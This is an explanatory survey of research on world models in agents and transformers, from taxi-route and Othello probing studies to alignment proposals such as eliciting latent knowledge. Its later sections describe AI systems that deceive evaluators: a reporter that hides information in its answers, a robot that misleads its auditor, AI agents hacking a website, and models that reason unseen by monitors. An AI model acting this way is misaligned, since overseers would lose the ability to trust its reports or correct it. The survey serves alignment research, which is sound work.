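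With a depth of 50, an allowed regret of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the error is above 0.18 at most 3% of the time. The theorem gives no bound for actions outside the set, so the robot can meet its standard without any information about what happens when it grabs at a distant block.

Leaving actions out of a model can be a large advantage. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions and the agent has 40 actions to choose from. Random search would take about 100 million attempts on average. With a model of only five actions, it would take 3,125 if those five include every action the task needs, but would never succeed otherwise. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore describe a search that sometimes tries the other 35 actions and adjusts how often it does so. Their bound for this search is about 110,000 attempts if the five actions are enough, and about 9.4 million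 if one step needs one of the other 35.

They also tested the idea with a language model that predicted the results of moving blocks with a simulated robot arm. When the language model first listed which actions were possible and the search considered only those (the partial model), the arm finished a three-block task in five steps on average. When the search considered every action (the full model), the arm never finished within the ten-step limit. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the partial model and −0.84 with the full one. There were only four runs of each. The experiment shows that a smaller model can work better when search is limited, but because the researchers imposed the restriction, it doesn't show that training would produce such a model.

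### What a competent system can leave out

The internal model principle for linear systems similarly lets a controller omit the dynamics of some outside signals, but only those that can't affect the error under any change the controller has to tolerate. Suppose the exosystem for a heated room includes the daily temperature cycle and the tide in a nearby harbour. If the tide has no effect on the room, the controller can cancel the temperature cycle without an oscillator at the tide's frequency. But Francis and Wonham's theorem requires regulation to keep working after small changes in how outside signals enter the plant. If one of those changes could let the tide affect the room, perhaps through a pipe that carries seawater, the controller needs a copy of the tide's dynamics too.

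In value equivalence, the sets of policies and functions have the same role as those changes. A model can omit anything that doesn't affect calculations using those policies and functions, so it can omit less as the sets grow. But the linear controller needs no model of the plant, whereas MuZero's model has to include the effects of its actions, at least on rewards and values, because its search compares those effects.

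Value equivalence describes models that are *sufficient* for good decisions. It doesn't show that a competent agent must have one, but it does limit what selection theorems can prove. If an agent can behave optimally under one reward with a wrong model, then no proof that assumes only optimal behaviour under that reward can guarantee that the agent has a more accurate one.

| What a system can omit | When the omission starts to matter |
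|---|---|
| Features that never affect its reward | A new goal depends on them |
| Differences between states with equal values and equivalent futures | A new reward makes one state better than the other |
| How widely outcomes vary, if only the average counts | The best next action depends on which outcome occurred |
| The results of actions it has no use for | The actions it relies on stop working |

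Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts such omissions as part of what a world model is, since a model only has to capture what is useful for prediction and decisions. But a model that is useful to the system may omit things that matter to people. If a robot's reward depends only on the parcels it delivers, its model can leave out whether it broke a vase on the way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use that model to oversee the robot.

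## Sequence models with inconsistent maps

MuZero's model can omit facts that don't affect its decisions. A network trained to continue sequences can have a worse fault. Its predictions can nearly always be right individually even though no possible world is consistent with all of them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this fault in networks trained on taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

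"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", and the transformers learned to predict the next turn. They never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

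Each transformer trained on one of three sets of routes: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (with street lengths changed at random to imitate traffic) or random walks. Each transformer's top choice for the next turn was legal almost every time. The one trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

### Three streets in a row

A legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has tracked the taxi's location, because many places allow the same turns. Suppose three two-way streets join corners A, B, C and D in a row from west to east. Every taxi starts at A.

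| Taxi's position | Legal next turns | Is "east, east" legal? |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | Yes |
| B | East or west | Yes |
| C | East or west | No |
| D | West | No |

Testing only the next turn can't distinguish B from C, but testing the next two turns can, because "east, east" is legal from B but not from C.

The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a result about formal languages from the late 1950s, makes this idea general. Let $L(s)$ be the set of all legal continuations of a history $s$. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when

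$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this. In both, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

- The *compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "east" and "east, east, west", which both end at B. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- The *distinction* test uses two histories that lead to different states, such as "east" and "east, east". *Recall* is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model allows after the first history but not the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

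A model that allowed both turns after every history would pass the compression test, but its recall for B and C would be zero. A model that counted turns and ignored their direction would fail the compression test. After "east, east, west" it would treat the taxi as being at D, when it is at B.

### An impossible Manhattan

In the Manhattan tests, a state consists of the taxi's position and destination. The table also gives the accuracy of a probe trained to read the current intersection from the transformer's activations.

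| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict, since a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference, so the pairs that failed probably failed on many continuations. Continuation length mattered much more. The random-walk model's compression score was 1.00 instead of 0.50 when continuations were one turn long.

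They also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its real position and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map from those routes was much closer to the real one. The model's errors therefore weren't random, though they could still have been systematic.

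### Forcing a detour

Vafa and colleagues next replaced some of each model's chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They did the same with two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The table gives the share of routes or games that remained valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 50% of moves |
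|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The shortest-path routes averaged about 40 turns, so if 1% of turns were detours, about a third of routes would contain at least one. The model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which means it failed on most of the routes with a detour.

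The random-walk model performed much better with detours, but when they replaced 75% of its turns, it succeeded only 74% of the time. Its success rate fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Detours barely affected the Othello model trained on random games, which scored 0.98 for compression, compared with 0.00 for the model trained on championship games.

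### Orbits without Newton's law

A detour changes the sequence but not the task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which in Newton's law is

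$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the transformer had predicted orbits by using this law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, a search for the formula that best fits some data. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance $r$ doesn't appear. For a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search gave Newton's law every time.

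A similar test on Othello suggests that such models instead tend to group together different boards with the same legal moves, as a model of the three-street town might group B with C. Vafa and colleagues trained a model further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

Learning to predict moves still taught the models a lot about the board. A transformer pretrained to predict moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So the orbit and Othello results are evidence only against a complete, reusable model.

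Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame some of the failure on how the orbit model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added noise during training, what the transformer learned depended on how much of the past it could use:

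- With only the last two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable from its activations ($R^2 \approx 0.999$).
- With 100 positions, the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit were almost perfectly readable, and the force was less so ($R^2 \approx 0.9$).

The second transformer predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. An ellipse is enough to continue any orbit in the training data, but it would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off course. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they didn't show that the first transformer would apply Newton's law to a new task.

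### Editing the board

The best evidence that sequence models do use a model of the world also comes from Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

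A nonlinear probe read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, although its input list of moves had not changed.

A nonlinear probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this worry by making similar edits with a much simpler method, adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works if the probe classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These experiments establish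 two of the four meanings of "contains a model": tracking and a limited form of use, since the network uses its representation of the board to choose a legal move but needn't look ahead.

The evidence from chess is weaker. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games, and the best made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. They then played each model against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply, and every model could be tricked. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, even an opponent that moved at random drew an illegal move in 11% of games after a familiar opening, and in 50% after 60 random moves.

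A probe could read the chess board too, but the models seemed to make little use of this information. In about 81% of cases where one of the opponents provoked an illegal move from the model trained on human games, the move was also illegal on the board the probe reported, so the activations contained enough information to rule it out. But Balogh and Jelasity read only the final layer, so an earlier layer might have used the board in a way they couldn't detect.

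### A good map and a lost driver

A probe can read the world's state from a network that still produces impossible routes, because it tests only whether the network's activations match that state (tracking), not how the network updates them (copying). A probe's accuracy is also usually averaged over ordinary histories, so the match could fail on unusual ones.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the original taxi transformers and found that the random-walk model has a good map after all. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the model uses this information, they took a taxi that was one turn from its destination and replaced the activation pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that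 would have been right from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible routes to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model packs the patterns for thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the taxi's true position is the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training. The pattern for another intersection can then become the strongest. This often does no harm, because intersections with similar patterns tend to have the same legal turns. When the legal turns differ, the model may send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

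Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories and found that the model represented the correct intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the histories the same, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So the model usually represents two histories as leading to the same place, and goes wrong later in the drive.

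Losing track of its position explains only some of the model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72% and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but most of the failures remained.

The original conclusion also still holds for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, though both models represented the direction of the destination. The earlier probe's accuracy of more than 90% was an average over positions on test routes, so busy intersections probably counted most toward it.

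Language models can similarly have information without using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes models that build a representation of a new environment from their prompt but sometimes fail to use it on tasks that require it.

### Larger models

The taxi, chess, Othello and orbit models are small by current standards, and each learned from only one kind of sequence, so their scores don't measure what large models can do. Vafa and colleagues also tested some large language models in 2024, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

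Their 2025 paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. This shows that the models didn't identify the law unprompted, but they may still have learned it.

Later results are better, but they come from different tests. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a text-based science simulation 73% of the time after three examples, and open models trained directly on such transitions reached 98%. Both figures are averages over single steps, and this kind of score was misleading for the taxi models.

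*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five newer language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write explicit world models of games. Of the 134 world models that passed a check for running properly, only 28 exactly matched the reference version, and most errors were extra structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a game can have several reasonable descriptions. An explicit model is much easier to inspect than a network's activations.

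### Detours as the missing perturbation

A model trained on shortest paths never has to recover from a wrong turn, so it can succeed without information about streets off the best route. (The theorem about agents with many goals gives no bound here, because reaching a destination is a single sub-goal.) Random walks contain many wrong turns, so training on them selects for models that can cope with detours.

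The random-walk model's much larger training set is probably not the main reason it did better than the shortest-path model. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was the same size as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, yet detours affected it as badly as they did the shortest-path model. More data of the same kind can still help, as can a different training objective. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training taxi models to predict several turns ahead improved compression and made them more robust to detours, though its tests forced detours on only 1% of turns.

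Detours play the same role here as changes to the plant do in the internal model principle. A model that relies on staying on a familiar route fails when it meets a detour, but the street map stays fixed, so a successful model would have to contain the map. Vafa and colleagues prove an exact result of this kind. If a model allows exactly the legal next moves after *every* legal history, it also allows exactly the legal continuations of every length. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, it must then distinguish any two histories that lead to different states.

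This is a selection theorem whose conclusion is extractability, because an outsider can identify the state from the continuations the model allows. For a recurrent network, which has only its memory of the past, the theorem also implies tracking, since two different states can't share the same memory. A transformer can reread the whole history at every step, so it doesn't have to store the state in advance.

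Like the internal model principle, the theorem requires perfect performance. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show that a program can perform almost perfectly without containing any information about the board. Their version has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. In more than 99% of positions, none of the seven columns is full, so a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move.

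Random detours can also miss failures that a deliberate search would find. Balogh and Jelasity tested a chess model trained on 10 million random games. A random opponent provoked an illegal move in 67% of games, while an opponent that looked one move ahead for the model's most likely mistake did so in 97%.

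## Alignment proposals that need an extractable world model

Rare failures matter most when people rely on a world model to judge whether an AI's actions are safe. At least four alignment proposals depend on a world model, though they don't all need the same things from it.

### Four proposals

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses the predictions to find actions whose results look good to people. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The predictor may contain information about the tampering, and *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training it to report that information. In the usual example, which Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also uses, a robber puts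 a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a diamond still on its pedestal.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a verifier should check an AI's plans against a world model before anyone carries them out. The verifier tries to prove that a plan satisfies a safety specification, such as keeping the chance of a chemical leak below one in a million. The proof is about the model, so a plan that passes could still be unsafe if the model is inaccurate.

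In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. The system is meant to be a world model itself, so nobody has to extract one from an agent.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes "retargeting the search", which means changing an AI's goal directly. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of something like "what the user intends", find the process the AI uses to search for plans, and make that concept the search's target.

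The table compares the proposals on five requirements.

| Requirement | ELK | Verified plans | Scientist AI | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Existence*: there is a model | Yes | Yes, but people could build it | Yes, as the aim of training | Yes, plus a search process |
| *Location*: researchers can find it | Well enough to train a reporter | Only if it comes from an AI | No | Yes, and the search too |
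| *Translation*: it can be put in human terms | Yes | Yes, in the specification's terms | Yes | For the target concept |
| *Coverage*: it includes what matters for safety | Yes, including events off camera | Yes, everything in the specification | Yes | For the target concept |
| *Use*: the system acts on it | No, people act on the reports | No, the verifier uses it | No | Yes |

### What a necessity theorem can supply

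The theorems about changed environments and many goals show that a world model exists, in the sense that an outsider can extract one. Their algorithms need only the agent's behaviour, so for some purposes researchers do not need to locate the model inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* points out that this kind of extraction works even when a network's weights are private, whereas researchers may have to retrain a probe whenever the agent or its environment changes. But an agent can have a good model and plan badly with it, in which case a probe might recover more of the model than the agent's behaviour reveals.

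These theorems assume a translation between human concepts and the agent's. The outsider at the sticky door asks for a certain number of openings, so the robot must already respond correctly to a goal that mentions doors and openings. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, introduces the ELK problem, whose core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Levine raises the same question about extracted models, since their variables might not correspond to human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's work on *natural latents* offers a first answer by giving conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. For ELK, a theorem of this kind would probably be more useful than another proof that a world model exists.

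The extracted world model covers only what the agent's tests depend on, and safety often depends on rare events. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and the verifier needs an error no larger than that. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the 2025 bound guarantees this accuracy only if the agent can pursue goals with more than two million sub-goals.

Even an honest report might not cover everything. *Is ELK enough?* describes "lazy" predictors that predict perfectly and efficiently, but even a full solution to ELK doesn't seem to extract all the information they have about what is wrong with a plan. In each example, a further question would have exposed the problem, but people would have to think to ask it.

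None of the theorems supplies use, which retargeting needs most.

### The price of extraction

Richens and colleagues present extracting an agent's world model as a way to make agents safer. AI systems can already make predictions in domains that people can't model, and it is hard to audit an agent that has better information about its environment than the auditor. Extraction would give the auditor that information. It would work best on agents that are good at long-term goals, and Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking to become important in those same agents. They leave scalable algorithms to future work.

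Extraction takes little work in a small environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If each goal involves 25 attempts, the auditor can find the agent's switching point in about five queries by halving the range each time, or about 10,000 queries in total. But if describing a robot's surroundings takes 100 yes-or-no features, there are about $10^{30}$ states, and the auditor cannot test every transition.

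The auditor also needs evidence that the agent is competent at the goals in the queries. A high success rate would be enough, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't have a failure rate above 0.1. But the most informative goals have close to even odds of success. At the sticky door, even a perfect robot succeeds only 62% of the time when $k = 7$, and that success rate is also compatible with a failure rate of 0.38. An auditor who ran enough trials to measure the success rate could instead count how often the door opened. Extraction is therefore useful only if competence at goals that people can check is good evidence of competence at goals they can't.

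The agent must also pursue the goals it receives. A robot trained to mislead its auditor could turn left for every $k$, and the algorithm would infer that the door almost never opens.

Random choices make extraction harder still, because a real experiment returns a single action and not the agent's exact policy. Levine's open problem about this is set in changed environments with yes-or-no variables and a known utility function. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, how many experiments does it take to find the causal graph and estimate every probability to within $\eta$, and how does that number depend on $\delta$?

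Distinguishing an agent that guesses "1" 55% of the time from one that guesses "1" half the time takes roughly 400 samples at 95% confidence, and nearly 10,000 if the figure is 51%. A network of ten binary variables with at most two direct causes each has up to 40 probabilities. If finding each one takes five settings with 400 samples per setting, finding all 40 takes roughly 80,000 experiments, not counting those needed to find which variables cause which. This is feasible for a language model, which researchers can restart from the same point as often as they like, but much harder for a robot.

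More samples can't remove the error caused by the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where researchers can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour, and then measuring how much error sampling adds.

### An impossibility theorem for honest answers

If the AI answered honestly, asking it questions would take much less work than extracting a model from its choices. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers.

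In one example, an AI learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $D$ the AI's label and $E$ the verdict of an evaluator, such as a human engineer. The AI's reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator can't observe $Y$, the reward can't depend directly on it.

As in Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent is a map from each distributional shift $\sigma$ to a policy $\pi_\sigma$. It is *robustly capable* on a set $\mathcal S$ of shifts, for a utility function $U$, if its policy is optimal under every one of them:

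$$\pi_\sigma \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_\sigma[U \mid \pi] \quad\text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal S.$$

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model and observations. If a football referee trusts accurate linesmen and repeats one of their rare mistakes, the referee's answer is honest but not truthful.

Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent whose regret is low enough and whose observations determine the answer. Such an agent has nearly correct probabilities, so its best guess is right. This treats the model an outsider could extract as the agent's own beliefs, which goes beyond what Richens and Everitt proved. The argument already relies on a necessity theorem, and the problem remains even if the agent's model is accurate.

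They then prove two results about training:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It gives the answer the evaluator will accept, even when a different answer is more likely to be true.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training shifts.

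The proof of the second result compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. Throughout training, the evaluator's verdict is the most likely answer, so the same policies are optimal for both goals and training scores cannot distinguish them. After training, if the code had a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest agent would label it incorrect, while an evaluation simulator would label it correct.

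The result follows almost directly from its assumption. If a method might produce any agent with a perfect training record, and an evaluation simulator has one, then the method might produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. It is useful mainly because it specifies what a solution has to change.

Some of the other assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, and even to define: the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, every question unambiguously refers to one of those variables, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. The first result also depends on Richens and Everitt's restrictions, including that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The second result does not depend on them.

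The theorem's conditions leave several ways out:

- Developers can improve the evaluator. The planet Neptune was a hidden variable for astronomers until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But developers probably can't observe everything they want to ask about.
- They can test cases where they have the answer for another reason. If they plant the bugs themselves, an agent that predicts what an engineer would notice will lose reward. An agent that predicts what the developers' records contain will not.
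- They can stop training from being indifferent, for example by using the agent's internal activations as feedback as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work.
- They can accept a high probability of honesty instead of certainty.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. For any particular design, this depends on whether its training is indifferent in the theorem's sense. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, intend it to be honest by design.

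### Trying to favour the honest reporter

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions to ELK. Many of the 197 entries let training look inside the predictor, so the impossibility theorem wouldn't rule them out. The aim was to favour a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, over a *human simulator*, which reports what someone watching the camera would believe. ARC gave 32 prizes but found a possible counterexample to each main type of proposal, including these:

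| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary even when the camera footage is the same | It uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among possible worlds that fit the footage |
| Penalize reporters that would help to predict what people believe | It scrambles its simulation of people so that nothing else can reuse it |
| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides information in its answers to questions that people can't check |
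| Penalize reading too many of the predictor's activations | It may need fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth |

These are worst cases, and some require further pessimistic assumptions. ARC didn't show that ordinary training would produce such reporters. But the counterexamples show that access to a network's activations doesn't by itself solve the problem.

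Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that could need much less translation. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between frames, the picture still doesn't change, but for a different reason. A detector that could recognize the usual reason could raise an alarm when that reason was absent, without identifying the theft. It would presumably also raise false alarms whenever something harmless but unfamiliar happened.

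### Redirecting a search

Retargeting would avoid the need for honest answers, because researchers would set the AI's goal themselves. Wentworth argues that this eliminates *inner alignment*, the problem of making a system pursue the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a good goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

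Retargeting an AI's search relies on the AI having both a suitable concept and a general-purpose search. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) objects that the AI's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy even if they exist. The search may be an even bigger problem. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* points out that a system can consider only a tiny share of all possible plans, so most of the work is in generating a few good candidates. If the heuristics that generate them are specific to the old goal, changing the target won't be enough. Another commenter gives the example of a strong chess program with the new goal of having as many pawns as possible. Its methods for judging which moves lead to a win would be little help.

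Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for new goals automatically. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. People also switch between very different tasks, which suggests that they have a search process that can take new targets.

MuZero gives some support to the sceptics. Its search is easy to find because its designers built it in, but the search relies heavily on guidance from the learned policy. Someone who gave MuZero a new target would still have a policy that suggested moves for the old target, and a model that was accurate mainly for those moves.

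Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. But MuZero played Breakout no better with search than with its policy alone, so a system can be competent without much help from search.

### What interpretability can do so far

Researchers can already find and change some features of large models. Levine's survey from September 2026 describes work on several publicly released chat models in which a single direction in the activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. This work locates the direction and shows that the model uses it, but the direction controls a behaviour and is not a model of the world. Levine also describes activation steering as often brittle and unreliable.

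*Sparse autoencoders* are networks that search for features more broadly, by learning to reconstruct activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are often easier to interpret than individual units, but Levine notes that they might only be a convenient way to describe the activations, not the features the network uses. Mathematicians have proved that such methods can recover the true directions if the features are sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Real networks break those conditions because some of their features tend to occur together.

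Researchers often test whether a network uses a feature by *activation patching*, which means replacing part of the network's activations with the values from a different input. A similar edit worked on the taxi model trained on random walks, but that model had only one city to represent, and researchers could compare its activations with the true map. They can't make such a comparison for a question if nobody knows the answer.

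In practice, developers monitor large models mostly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Levine reports that investigators relied on such transcripts after AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Levine also reports that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning down, which makes better access to their internals more urgent.

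### The case without a theorem

Each of the four proposals needs a usable world model in one particular case, not a guarantee about every capable system. Researchers can look for that model without first proving it exists. The existence of a world model is also the requirement least in doubt for large language models, which couldn't answer so many questions about the world without a lot of information about it. Developers of verified plans and Scientist AI can build or train a world model on purpose, so they don't need a theorem about what other training would produce.

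Some approaches can use imperfect interpretability tools. The commenter who doubted that AI systems would have a retargetable search prefers methods such as debate, in which one AI points out flaws in another's arguments. Even a crude reading of activations could let a debater show that its opponent was considering how to make a pathogen, whereas retargeting requires researchers to find both the concept and the search.

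A reporter that detected most camera tampering would be better than cameras alone. A guard could check any warning that the diamond was gone, but would have much less reason to trust a report that it was safe, because a human simulator would give the same report after a theft hidden from the cameras.
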